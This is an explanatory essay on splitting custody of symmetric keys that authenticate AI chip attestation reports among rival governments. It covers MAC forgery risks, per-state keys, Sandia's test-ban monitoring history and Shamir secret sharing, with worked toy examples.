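# Splitting custody of symmetric chip-verification keys among rival governments

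## What would governments check, and why could the checker forge it?

AI chips are specialised processors, designed by a handful of companies, that data centres use by the thousand to train and run large AI models. The United States restricts their export to China and some other countries. Some researchers propose going further, with treaties under which rival states would accept limits on large-scale AI development, each on condition that it can check whether the others comply. Checking compliance with either export controls or treaties depends on facts about individual chips, such as where a chip is and what firmware (the low-level software inside the device) it runs.

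Chips can supply some of these facts themselves. A *chip report*, which engineers call an attestation, is a message from an AI chip that contains its identity, firmware, location or use. A foreign government can rely on the report only if it can tell that the chip produced it and that nobody altered it on the way. Cryptography offers two ways to check this. With a digital signature, the chip signs the report with a private key that it alone holds, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. With a *symmetric key*, the chip and the checker hold the same secret. Symmetric keys are fast and should withstand quantum computers, but anyone who holds the key to check a report can also use it to forge one, which is a problem between rivals.

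A possible remedy is to split custody of the key among several governments, so that they check reports together and none can forge one alone. Nobody appears to have built such a system for AI chips, so the arguments for and against it draw on cryptography, arms-control engineering and older shared-custody systems, and are partly inference.

### From the chip to the checker

The nearest working example is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that the American chip designer NVIDIA offers to owners of its data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of AI chip). By NVIDIA's own account, a check runs like this:

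1. The data-centre operator installs an agent, a small open-source program, on the server that houses the chips. The agent asks a chip for "evidence", meaning measurements of its firmware and configuration.
2. The chip signs the measurements with a private key. A certificate on the chip ties that key to NVIDIA.
3. The agent sends the signed evidence over a secure channel to NVIDIA's attestation service.
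4. The service compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA generates when it builds the firmware, and returns pass or fail.
5. The operator sees the result on a dashboard and can download a report.

The service does this daily or on demand. It monitors three generations of chip but attests only the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use the tool. They must "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to the press release quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office. Earlier that month, NVIDIA had made enrolment a condition of official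 partner status for cloud firms in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. NVIDIA says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but that figure may include older chips that the service monitors without attesting.

Parts of the requirement are still unsettled. NVIDIA gave neither a start date nor a method for checking location during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no published penalties. Legislation may make it firmer. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that by 4 December the Chip Security Act had cleared the last objection to its inclusion in the annual US defence bill, though Congress had yet to pass the bill.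 The March 2026 committee text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. That mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or physical inspection.

Checking a chip's location by its replies depends on keeping its key secret. A year earlier an NVIDIA official had described a method that estimates a chip's position from the delay in its replies to NVIDIA-run servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the device that replied is no more than 1,500 km away. But that device may not be the chip. A smuggler who has the chip's key can put an ordinary computer near the server to answer on time while the chip is on another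 continent.

A single American company now does all of this checking, and its results go to American auditors. Under a treaty, the chip would sit in a *host state*, the state on whose territory the reporting chips operate. The chip's report would pass through the operator's server and then over networks under the host state's jurisdiction before it reached a verifying government abroad. The host state could read, delay or drop anything on that path unless the cryptography prevented it. The verifying government would send a fresh random number with each request, and the chip would have to include that number in its answer, so the operator could not replay last month's clean report. The host state could still drop a report, but it could not change one without the key.

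### Why the power to check is the power to forge

Symmetric cryptography authenticates a message with a *message authentication code* (MAC), a function that turns the message and a symmetric key into a short *tag*. The chip computes tag = MAC(key, report) and sends the tag with the report. The checker, who has the same key, recomputes the tag from the report it receives and accepts the report if the two tags match.

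In a toy version with small numbers, the secret key is the pair 7 and 20, and all arithmetic wraps around at 101. The tag for report number *m* is 7*m* + 20. Suppose report 12 means "this chip is at its declared site". The chip computes 7 × 12 + 20 = 104, which wraps to 3, and sends (12, 3). The government with the key does the same calculation, gets 3 and accepts the report. An operator who lacks the key and wants to change the report has to guess the new tag, with a 1 in 101 chance of success. The government can compute the tag for any report. If report 13 means "this chip is at an undeclared site", the government computes 7 × 13 + 20 = 111, which wraps to 10, and now has (13, 10). This pair is a *forgery*, because its tag is valid and passes the same check as a genuine report, but the chip never produced it.

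The toy key is safe for only one report, because two tags are enough to solve for both secret numbers. Practical MACs such as HMAC, which uses a hash function (a function that scrambles any input into a short fixed-length digest), have keys of 128 bits or more and stay safe over vast numbers of messages. Like the toy's, their security guarantee covers only people without the key. Even after seeing many valid report–tag pairs, such a person cannot produce a valid tag for a new report except by a lucky guess.

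This problem has already come up in research on governing AI chips. In *Part II* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (flexHEG), Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. Because units in AI work often send the same data to many others, the design gives each sender a single symmetric key that all its recipients share. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that an attacker who compromises one recipient can use this key to read or spoof the sender's transmissions. To mitigate this, they suggest that the sender use its private key to periodically sign a digest of what it has sent. This public-key signature shows that the data came from the sender, which the shared key cannot do.

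A second, equally important consequence is that a government cannot prove a violation to an ally by sharing a true report and its tag, because the ally cannot tell whether the chip or the government made the tag. Sharing the key as well doesn't help, because it only confirms that someone with the key made the tag.

But a checker can forge reports because it holds the key, not because it learns the verdict. A government that submitted a report and its tag to a sealed process that returned only "valid" or "invalid" would learn whether to believe the report. To forge a report with a 128-bit tag, it would have to guess the tag, and each guess would have about a 1 in 2^128 chance of success. Every scheme for shared checking tries to let governments learn the verdict without holding the key.

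Digital signatures separate the ability to check evidence from the ability to forge it by design. The chip computes signature = Sign(private key, report), and the checker runs Verify(public key, report, signature). Knowing the public key doesn't let anyone sign, so in principle every government could check Fleet Intelligence's evidence without being able to fake it. But checkers have to trust the certificate that ties a public key to a genuine chip, and whoever controls the certifying key at the top of the chain could certify a key that was never in a chip. In practice, the operator also gets a pass or fail from NVIDIA's service rather than checking the signatures directly. Intel runs an attestation service that supports NVIDIA's H100 and B200 chips too. How useful such a service is to a sceptical government depends on whether it verifies the signatures itself or relays NVIDIA's answer.

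The main reason to consider symmetric keys for chip verification is that a large quantum computer could break the most widely used signatures. RSA and elliptic-curve signatures rest on mathematical problems that such a computer could solve with Shor's algorithm. Its owner could work out the private key from the public one and forge reports from any chip. The best known quantum attack on symmetric keys, Grover's algorithm, cuts the search for a 256-bit key from 2^256 steps to about 2^128, which is still infeasible. The threat is more serious for chips than for websites, because chips stay in service for years and some carry their keys in permanent circuitry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one proposed design that checks operating licences with elliptic-curve signatures and stores the public keys in read-only memory, which nobody could patch after a quantum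 break. The paper also cites an estimate that such on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and a further four years to deploy widely, so a design begun now might be used mostly in the 2030s. Newer signature schemes are designed to resist quantum attack, and whether they make symmetric keys unnecessary is a separate question.

### Who would gain from a forged report

The host state would want to send false "compliant" reports, and it is in the best position to do so because it controls the network that carries them. If it had the key, it could keep sending foreign governments clean reports while the real chips did something else. Inspected parties do sometimes keep inspectors out. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told a US Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that the company had put a customer, Megaspeed, on a no-sale list after some shipment inspections were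 blocked, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang added that NVIDIA had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Blocked inspections prove little by themselves, but they are why remote reports look attractive.

A rival state would want false "violation" reports because they could justify sanctions or give it an excuse to leave or break a treaty. Forgery is easier for the rival than for the host state, because the rival can write a report at home and announce that it arrived, without slipping anything into a network. The rival's ability to forge also damages genuine reports, even if the rival never uses it. A host state caught in a real violation can reply that its accuser holds the key and made up the evidence, and the cryptography can't settle the dispute.

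The chip maker is a party too, because it may keep a copy of any key it creates and installs. It has a commercial interest in clean reports, which keep its customers eligible to buy and spare it awkward questions about its supply chain, such as those Huang faced when he conceded that computers with NVIDIA chips had reached China illegally. (He denied that the company had knowingly diverted anything.) Nobody has accused NVIDIA of falsifying attestations, but a maker with sales at stake is a poor candidate for neutral referee.

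The maker's home state could pressure or infiltrate the company to obtain keys. It would have reason to forge "compliant" results for its own and its allies' chips, and "violation" results for its rivals'. Beijing takes this sort of risk seriously. TRT World reported that China's cybersecurity regulator questioned NVIDIA over whether location features could serve as backdoors for US access. NVIDIA denies that they could.

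In a reciprocal treaty, each government would be host to its own chips and a rival to the other governments, so each would have both motives. The United States would also be home to the leading chipmaker.

### Four tests

These motives suggest what any sharing arrangement has to achieve. Four tests cover it.

1. **No government forges alone.** No single government, using everything it holds, can produce a valid tag for a report that the chip never made.
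2. **No government blocks checking alone.** If one government refuses to take part, or loses its equipment, the others can still check a report that has arrived.
3. **Honest governments reach the same verdict.** Given the same report, governments that follow the procedure all accept it or all reject it. Otherwise a violator could send something that convinces one capital and fails in another, and leave the treaty's members to quarrel.
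4. **Outsiders can be convinced.** A government or international body that holds no part of the key can tell a genuine report from a fabricated one without taking any single government's word for it.

A threshold rule lets any *t* of *n* participants act together, while fewer cannot. With two governments, no such rule can ensure both that neither can forge alone and that neither can block alone. If both must take part, either can block, and if only one is needed, either can forge. Adding a third participant allows a two-of-three rule that meets both requirements, but two of the three can then collude.

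"Blocking" has to be read narrowly here, because a host state can always stop a report by unplugging a chip or cutting a cable, however foreign governments divide the keys. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that an agreement can address this by defining refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, or by presuming from it that the state has something to hide, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does.

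If every government holds the same symmetric key, the scheme passes two of the four tests, because nobody can block checking and all honest governments agree. It fails the other two, because every government can forge and no outsider has reason to believe any of them. If each chip has a sound signature key instead, the scheme passes all four tests, provided that governments trust the certificates and no quantum computer has broken the mathematics. Splitting symmetric keys is worth the trouble only if it comes close to that standard.

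### What existing proposals share out

Several proposals for controlling AI chips already give more than one government a say, mostly over the chips' *rules*. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first part of the flexHEG series, suggests that the power to set a chip's rules could lie with anyone from its owner to "a quorum of states", and that a chip could require several states' approval before a large training run. One design goal in the second part is that the chip accepts a rule change only if enough stakeholders, named in advance, have authorised it. Different kinds of update could need different approvers, and an update could change who approves the next one.

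In the flexHEG design, the chip signs its own claims with a private key, so anyone with the public key can check them without a quorum. A tamper sensor wipes the private key if anyone breaks into the enclosure.

Baker and colleagues, in a working paper mostly by RAND researchers, describe six largely independent layers of verification, from security features inside the chip to whistleblower programmes and national intelligence. They identify untrusted suppliers as a severe problem for the on-chip layer. For the layers outside the chip, they rely on monitoring devices that the parties vet jointly, and they recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action. Sharing control of hardware and decisions in this way addresses concerns about the maker and its home state more directly than any key scheme could, because a secret key gives little assurance if one side doesn't trust the chip's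 design.

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and finds that those a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering of computation and hardware-embedded enforcement, are the least mature. This limits what any arrangement of keys can deliver, because a MAC or signature proves that a particular chip sent a message but not that the measurement in it is correct. A chip with a faulty or subverted meter will still authenticate a wrong number.

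An older idea avoids shared custody by having one international body do the checking. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and a Secure Chips Agreement with unique chip identifiers, a registry and random audits. He also describes an existing proposal under which auditors send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips and treat a late answer as a sign of undeclared use. Such an agency would need only public keys if the chips used signatures, but with symmetric keys it could forge a report from any registered chip, so member states would have to trust it completely. Petrie and colleagues consider it extremely difficult, in the present international system, to find or create a body that all major powers would trust with that authority. If they are right, no single neutral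 custodian is available, which is the first argument for splitting the key.

None of these proposals appears to split a symmetric checking key, but they are only a few prominent works, and others may have suggested it. Where they describe how a chip proves its claims or checks a licence, they use private and public keys. They may not all assume public-key multisignatures, in which a chip counts valid signatures from a list of approvers. Phrases such as "a quorum of states" specify how many must agree but not which cryptography to use.

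The pattern arises because approvals and reports travel in opposite directions. When governments approve a rule, each can sign with its own private key, and the chip counts the valid signatures using a stored list of public keys, so no two governments need a common secret. A report goes from one chip to many readers who distrust one another, and with symmetric cryptography every reader needs a secret that matches the chip's. The most direct way to keep those readers from sharing one secret is to give the chip a different key for each of them.

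## Could each government simply hold its own key to every chip?

Under *separate keys per state*, each chip shares a different symmetric key with each government. With five governments, A to E, each chip leaves the factory with five unrelated keys. For every report, it computes five tags, MAC(key A, report) through MAC(key E, report), and attaches them all. Government C checks its own tag and ignores the other four.

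If five governments each hold their own key to every chip, their five 16-byte tags add 80 bytes to each report. A million chips reporting once a day would send 80 megabytes of tags a day, which a fast home internet connection can carry in seconds. The governments need no new cryptography, and they never have to meet or run a computation together. Splitting a single key among custodians is more complicated, so it is only justified if it achieves something that five separate keys can't.

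### Who can fool whom

Government A has key A, so it can write any report and attach a valid tag A. It can't compute the tag that B checks, so a report it forges alone will pass only its own check.

| Who cheats | Valid tags they can make | Who would accept the forgery |
|---|---|---|
| A host state with no key | None | Nobody |
| A alone | 1 | A |
| A and B together | 2 | A and B |
| A, B, C and D together | 4 | Everyone except E |
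| Anyone with copies of all five keys | 5 | Everyone |

Separate keys protect against forgery better than a threshold rule does. If five governments split one key so that any three can use it, three colluders can forge a report that the other two accept. With separate keys, even four colluders can't get a forgery past the fifth government. Theft also does less damage, because a spy who steals one government's key can fool only that government, and the other four can keep verifying reports while it replaces the key. But all of this assumes that nobody kept copies of the keys when they went into the chip.

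The arrangement therefore easily passes two of the four tests. No government can forge a report that another accepts, and none can block checking, because each government checks reports in its own building. Problems arise when governments compare results or try to convince someone else.

### Sandia's seismometers

In the early 1970s, American engineers faced the problem of convincing someone else. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, was working on seismic stations that would sit in the Soviet Union and detect underground tests that breached a proposed test ban. In *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* (presented in 1987), Gustavus Simmons describes what his group at Sandia tried.

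The United States wanted to know that nobody had altered the station's data on the way. The Soviets wanted to read everything that left their territory, to be sure the station sent only seismic data. In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues, Stewart and Stokes, found a compromise. The station would send its data unencrypted, followed by a short encrypted tag, an early form of MAC. The Soviets could read the data at once, but they couldn't read the tag until the Americans handed over the key afterwards. They would then recompute the tag to confirm that it contained no hidden message. With a new key for each block of data, the Soviets would have to wait for each key only about as long as a signal takes to go to a satellite relay and back.

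This is the separate-keys arrangement with a single government checking. Simmons thought it good enough if the United States meant to respond to a violation on its own, but not if it had to persuade the United Nations or NATO, because the Soviets could dismiss the data as an American forgery. The United States had responded on its own in 1962, when it resumed atmospheric tests after the Soviets broke a moratorium.

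Public-key cryptography, which researchers first published in 1976, did not solve this by itself. In Sandia's next design, the Americans would put a private key inside the sealed package in the borehole and give the Soviets the matching public key. The Soviets could then read and check everything in real time. But the Americans still knew the private key and could use it to sign fake messages, so the Soviets could still call any incriminating message a forgery.

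Sandia also considered having the host, the monitor and an arbiter each contribute to a key that none of them would know. One version combined three independent keys with *exclusive or*, which compares two strings of bits and outputs 1 wherever they differ. This was an early form of the split keys that rival governments might use for chips. Simmons found no flaw in its logic, but Sandia dropped it because of practical difficulties over whose equipment the parties could trust.

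In the design that replaced it, each party builds its own unit for the borehole, with a private key that only it knows. The seismic data pass through the units in turn, and each unit encrypts the output of the one before. Everyone receives all the matching public keys, so anyone can undo the layers and read the data. The units can use different algorithms and key lengths. A forger would need every private key. Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, concluded that an undetectable forgery would require all the parties to collude.

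The layers that the 1988 paper calls "private authentication channels" were public-key channels, as the 1987 account makes clear, rather than secret keys shared between pairs of parties. The arbiters' role depends on this. An arbiter has its own unit in the chain, so it can trust that layer without trusting the host or the monitor, and it can also check everyone else's layers. A host that wants to disown a damaging message can publish its private key and claim that anyone could have forged the message, but this exposes only the host's own layer. In the worst case Simmons identified for the monitor, all the other parties conspire against it. The monitor would still know whether a message was genuine, but it could not persuade an outsider.

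### Proof without signatures

Judging from how MACs work, five MACs on a chip report can do part of what Simmons's chain did. If A receives a report that reveals a violation, tag A alone will prove nothing to B. But if the chip sends all five tags to every government, A can forward them with the report, and B can check tag B. A could not have made that tag, so a valid one gives B good evidence that the report came from the chip. C, D and E can check their own tags in the same way.

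A state with no key can't check a report itself, but it can ask the five governments for their verdicts and believe the report if it trusts at least one that vouches for it. It would be better to give likely arbiters their own keys before the chips ship, much as Sandia gave its arbiters their own units. Including one neutral body would add a sixth key and bring the tags to 96 bytes in total. The body could not forge a report that any government would accept, so they would not have to trust it much. But if it reported a violation, the accused state could still say that the body had invented the evidence, unless other key holders confirmed it.

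The host state can't read the 80 bytes (640 bits) of tags, so it could fear that a chip built abroad hides stolen data in them. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, describes a similar problem with a protocol that the United States considered in 1978. The protocol would have let the Soviets verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. To be acceptable to the Soviets, the messages needed signatures that they could check and the Americans could not forge. But such signatures could carry hidden information, and ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo in a thousand. The 1972 compromise offers a remedy for chips. The chip would use a fresh key for each report, and each government would disclose its key to the host after receiving the report. The host could then recompute the tag and confirm that it hid no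 other data. Disclosure would be safe as long as the government accepted no further reports under that key.

### What the test ban treaty adopted

By 1996 the planned monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had to serve many governments rather than two. In a Sandia study that year, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, Draelos weighed the effects of authenticating data at various points in the network, or not at all. He recommended authentication at all critical stations, and public-key authentication for multilateral regimes such as the test ban.

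The arithmetic supports him. More than 180 states have signed the treaty, so if each had its own symmetric key, every station would have to store more than 180 secrets and attach at least 2,880 bytes of tags to each message. An elliptic-curve signature that every member can check typically takes 64 bytes. Simmons's argument about arbiters also favors signatures, because the treaty's members would have to persuade one another that a violation had occurred.

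Draelos's companion paper, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, extended the recommendation to the commands that operators send to stations and called for tamper protection on the sensors. Craft's *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* then proposed a public-key system for creating and distributing the keys.

The network did adopt signatures. According to Sandia's *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014), a security token at each station generates the station's private and public keys. A certificate authority vouches for the public key by issuing a certificate, which goes into a directory. The station attaches an elliptic-curve signature to each frame of data. The International Data Centre, which processes the network's data, and the members' national data centres fetch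 the certificates and check the signatures themselves. If a signature fails, the international centre doesn't use the data to detect events.

The network supplements cryptography with other safeguards because a valid signature, like a valid tag on a chip report, doesn't show that the measurement behind it is right. Locks with intrusion switches protect the equipment, and analysts compare each station's signals with those from the rest of the network and look for sudden changes in the station's background noise.

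Nuclear safeguards, the inspections that check whether states divert nuclear material, adopted signatures more slowly. Sandia's first remotely monitored seals, which report when someone opens a container, used symmetric keys. *Key Management Strategies for Safeguards Authentication and Encryption* (Coram, Hymel and colleagues, 2014) gives two reasons. The seals ran on batteries for several years, and MACs need much less computation than signatures. MACs also need only simple electronics, which a suspicious inspectorate could take apart to look for hidden features. But staff had to load each key from outside the seal, where an adversary might steal it. The next generation of seals created their own private keys and signed their messages.

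The battery argument doesn't apply to AI chips, which draw hundreds of watts and in some cases already sign their reports. The inspection argument might apply, since a small MAC circuit is easier to examine than a signature engine. But rivals would also have to inspect the circuitry that does the measuring, so using a MAC may not save them much work.

### Fewer tags than governments

Giving each checker its own tag means sending thousands of tags when there are thousands of checkers, as in internet broadcasting. Cryptographers call this setting *multi-receiver authentication*. Some schemes for it send fewer tags, but a large enough coalition of checkers can forge tags. In 1992, Desmedt, Frankel and Yung proposed one based on polynomials.

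A toy version uses arithmetic that wraps around at 101. The chip's secrets are two straight lines, 20 + 3*x* and 7 + 5*x*. Each government has a public number *x* and receives only the values of the two lines at that point. Government 1 (*x* = 1) gets 23 and 12, and government 2 (*x* = 2) gets 26 and 17. To authenticate report 12, the chip multiplies the second line by 12 and adds it to the first, which gives 104 + 63*x*, or 3 + 63*x* after wrapping. It sends 3 and 63 to everyone as the tag. Government 1 puts its public number into 3 + 63*x* and gets 66. Its secret values give 23 + 12 × 12 = 167, which also wraps to 66, so it accepts the report. Government 2 gets 28 from both calculations and accepts too.

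Government 1 knows one point on each secret line. Many lines pass through that point, so it can't tell what government 2 expects to see, and a forgery has a 1 in 101 chance of fooling government 2. Two governments together know two points on each line, which is enough to work out both lines and forge reports that everyone accepts. To resist larger coalitions, the chip uses curves with more coefficients. A tag needs *w* + 1 numbers to resist any *w* colluders, however many governments there are. With five governments and two colluders, a tag needs three numbers instead of five.

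One drawback is that each key is safe for only a fixed number of reports (one, in the toy version), unlike an ordinary MAC key. Another is that security fails abruptly. With separate keys, each extra colluder adds one more valid tag, but here, once there are too many colluders, they can fool everybody.

*Multicast security* (Canetti, Garay and colleagues, 1999) uses ordinary MACs instead. The sender tags each message once with every key in a pool. Each receiver holds a different subset of the keys and checks the tags made with them. The subsets are chosen so that a coalition of receivers, up to a fixed size, is very unlikely to hold all the keys of any particular receiver outside it.

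Five governments could check a chip's reports using four keys instead of five. A would hold keys 1 and 2, B keys 1 and 3, C keys 1 and 4, D keys 2 and 3, and E keys 2 and 4. No government holds both of another's keys, so none can alone forge a report that another would accept. Each report carries four tags, or 64 bytes in total. But if A and B collude, they hold keys 1, 2 and 3 and can forge a report that D would accept. Protecting against any two colluders takes at least five keys, which is as many as giving each government its own.

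The general scheme, which assigns keys at random, needs about 4*e*(*w* + 1) ln(1/*p*) bits of tags, where *e* is about 2.718, *w* is the number of colluders and *p* is the chance that a forgery fools a given receiver. Separate tags for *n* receivers need *n* log₂(1/*p*) bits for the same protection. The random scheme is therefore shorter only above about 15 receivers if it has to resist one forger, and above about 22 if it has to resist two colluding forgers. For a treaty among a handful of rivals, separate tags are the better choice. A better design couldn't shrink the tags much, because cryptographers have proved that a short tag that resists every coalition has to rely on a digital signature.

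### When one tag arrives damaged

The host state can make honest governments disagree without holding a key, because the reports cross its network. If it flips one bit of tag C, then A, B, D and E accept the report and C rejects it, so the arrangement fails the third test. The host might, for instance, damage the tags of the governments least inclined to believe an accusation.

Partly valid sets of tags are also ambiguous. Suppose a report arrives at a joint meeting with a valid tag from government A and four invalid ones. The tags don't show whether the host damaged the four or A forged the report and filled the other places with random bits.

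The governments can settle the matter by majority vote. Each posts its verdict on a common record, and the treaty treats the report as genuine if at least three of the five vouch for it. Everyone applies the same rule to the same record, so they all reach the same official verdict. Two dishonest governments can't get a forged report accepted, and they can't block a genuine one if all the tags arrive intact. The host can still ruin a report by damaging three tags, but it gains no more than it would by cutting the cable. The treaty can class the report as missing, require another and, as Baker and colleagues suggest for refusals to cooperate, count repeated failure as a violation.

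Counting the governments' verdicts lets three colluding governments produce a false official verdict. A split key would give the treaty the same three-of-five threshold, but counting needs no joint cryptography, and the two honest governments at least know that they have been cheated.

The chip can also help governments recover from damaged tags. It computes a second tag for each government, covering the report and all five first tags, which doubles the total to 160 bytes. If A's second tag is valid, A knows that its copy of tag C is exactly the one the chip sent. When C complains of a bad tag, A sends its copy, and C can accept it without trusting A, because A cannot forge C's tag. To prevent this, the host would have to damage what every honest government receives, which again amounts to sending nothing.

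The second layer does not help against a chip whose firmware the host has subverted, because the chip can compute a wrong tag for C and A's second tag will still be valid. No arrangement of separate MAC keys can rule this out, because A cannot check a tag meant for C. A signature avoids this problem because everyone checks the same value.

### States that join late

A state that joins the treaty after the chips have shipped has no key in any of them. The simplest fix is for the maker to install spare keys. Thirty-two spares of 16 bytes each take up only 512 bytes, but somebody has to guard the matching copies for years, and whoever guards them could later fool the newcomer.

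Another way is for the existing members to help the newcomer set up a key with the chip. Each of the five sends the chip a random number, encrypted and authenticated with keys that only it and the chip share, and gives the same number to the newcomer by courier. The chip and the newcomer each combine the five numbers with exclusive or to get the new key. The host sees only encrypted traffic, and all five members would have to pool their numbers to learn the key. But if a member gives the newcomer a wrong number, the newcomer's key won't match the chip's, and the newcomer can't immediately tell which member was responsible. The chip also has to accept instructions to add keys, which gives attackers another target.

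A state that leaves causes much less trouble. It keeps its key, but it could only ever use that key to forge tags that it alone checks, so the chips can stop computing its tag.

Latecomers are hardly a problem in the test-ban network, because a new member needs no secret from any station. Its data centre fetches the certificates from the directory and can then check signatures from every station, including those built before it joined.

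## What does splitting one key into shares protect, and what does it leave exposed?

Separate keys leave each government with evidence that only it can check. If the chip instead attached a single tag and the governments checked it together, they would all see the same result. The chip would need only one symmetric key, but no government could hold the whole key. Each would be a *custodian*, a government or body that holds part of the checking power, and would keep a *share*, a piece of the split key that by itself reveals nothing about the key.

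### Splitting a key

The simplest split uses exclusive or (XOR), as in Sandia's abandoned three-key design. Suppose the key is the four bits 1011. Whoever splits the key, called the *dealer*, gives government A a random string, 0110, and gives government B the XOR of that string with the key, 1101. A and B can XOR their strings to recover the key. Neither learns anything about the key from its own string, because each of the 16 possible keys fits exactly one string that the other might hold.

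With five governments, the dealer gives random strings to four of them and gives the fifth the XOR of the key with all four strings. Any four governments that pool their strings still learn nothing about the key. But all five have to take part in every check, and if one loses its string, the key can't be recovered.

XOR can also produce a 3-of-5 rule, with more strings. Five governments form ten pairs, so the dealer splits the key into ten strings, one for each pair, and gives each string to the three governments outside that pair. Any three governments then hold all ten strings between them, but any two lack one. Each government stores six strings, and that number rises quickly as the group grows. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) opens with a padlock version of this problem, in which a cabinet must open only when at least six of eleven scientists are present. This requires 462 locks,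 with 252 keys for each scientist.

Shamir's scheme gives each participant one share, no longer than the secret, whatever the threshold. For a 3-of-5 rule, the dealer encodes the key in a random parabola and gives each government one point on it. It takes three points to determine a parabola, so two governments cannot recover the key.

In a small example, all arithmetic wraps around at 17. The key is 13, and the dealer picks the random numbers 10 and 2 to make f(x) = 13 + 10x + 2x². The key is the value at x = 0, which nobody receives. Government 1 gets f(1) = 25, which wraps to 8. Governments 2 to 5 get 7, 10, 0 and 11 in the same way.

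Governments 1, 2 and 3 recover the key using an identity that holds for every parabola: f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). (For f(x) = a + bx + cx², the right-hand side multiplies b by 3 − 6 + 3 = 0 and c by 3 − 12 + 9 = 0, leaving only a.) They compute 3·8 − 3·7 + 10 = 13. Other trios use different multipliers. Governments 2, 4 and 5 use 9, 12 and 14, and compute 9·7 + 12·0 + 14·11 = 217, which also wraps to 13.

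Without government 3's share, governments 1 and 2 know only that the key is 3·8 − 3·7, or 3, plus that share. The share is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 16, and so is the key. No amount of computing, even on a quantum computer, would help them find the key.

### Forging against blocking

The choice of threshold depends on which custodians are likely to work together. Let *b* be the size of a bloc, meaning a group of custodians who do so. Under a *t*-of-*n* rule, a bloc can rebuild the key and forge reports if *b* is at least *t*. It can block checking by refusing to take part if *b* is at least *n* − *t* + 1, because fewer than *t* custodians then remain. With five custodians, the possible rules compare as follows.

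| Rule | Smallest bloc that can forge | Smallest bloc that can block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

A bloc needs *t* of the *n* shares to forge and *n* − *t* + 1 to block. These numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so making forging harder makes blocking easier. To stop a bloc holding *b* shares from doing either, *t* must be at least *b* + 1 and at most *n* − *b*, which is possible only if *n* is at least 2*b* + 1.

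Two rivals have *n* = 2, which is too few even for *b* = 1, so each can either forge or veto. A 3-of-5 rule stops any two custodians from doing either. Shamir recommended the same proportions for guarding a key against accidents and thieves, because an owner with 2*t* − 1 shares can lose *t* − 1 of them and have another *t* − 1 copied without losing the key or its secrecy. He also warned that requiring everyone's consent gives each member a veto that can paralyse the group.

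For a treaty, *b* has to count allies together. If three of the five custodians are close allies, they can both forge and block under a 3-of-5 rule, so for practical purposes they hold the key. Adding two more of their allies makes things worse. The useful additions are custodians that would not side with either camp, and there may not be many. A host state that holds a share of the keys to its own chips should be counted with its allies.

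Giving governments different numbers of shares can compensate for alliances of unequal size. In Shamir's example, signing a company's cheques takes three shares. The president has three, each vice-president two and each executive one, so the president can sign alone and a vice-president needs one colleague. When governments hold different numbers of shares, *n* and *b* in the arithmetic above count shares instead of governments.

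Suppose three allies face a single rival, and one neutral state also takes part. The dealer could give the rival three shares and every other state one, and set the threshold at four of the seven shares. Neither camp can then forge or block by itself, but whichever camp wins over the neutral state can forge. With three neutral states there are nine shares, and a threshold of four, five or six still prevents either camp from forging or blocking alone. At six, a camp needs all three neutrals to forge but only one to block, and at four those numbers are reversed.

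A high threshold looks better for chips because an accepted forgery could trigger sanctions before anyone discovers it. Blocking is visible, since everyone knows which custodians withheld their shares, and the treaty can penalise them.

Shehata, Han and Thyagarajan (2025), in *Verifiable Weighted Secret Sharing*, note that giving a participant of weight *w* the shares of *w* separate participants becomes inefficient in large systems such as blockchains. Their alternative cut bandwidth by a factor of up to 20 in a case study of Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. However, it has two thresholds, and it is unclear whether a group whose weight falls between them can recover the secret. For a treaty with a dozen shares per chip, the small bandwidth saving would not justify this ambiguity.

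### The first check gives the key away

A 3-of-5 rule stops a lone forger only until the first check. Checking a report's MAC requires the whole key, so in the toy example governments 1, 2 and 3 combine their shares of 8, 7 and 10 to rebuild the key, 13, and check the tag. All three now know the key, as does anyone who was watching the machine, and any of them can forge later reports from that chip without the others.

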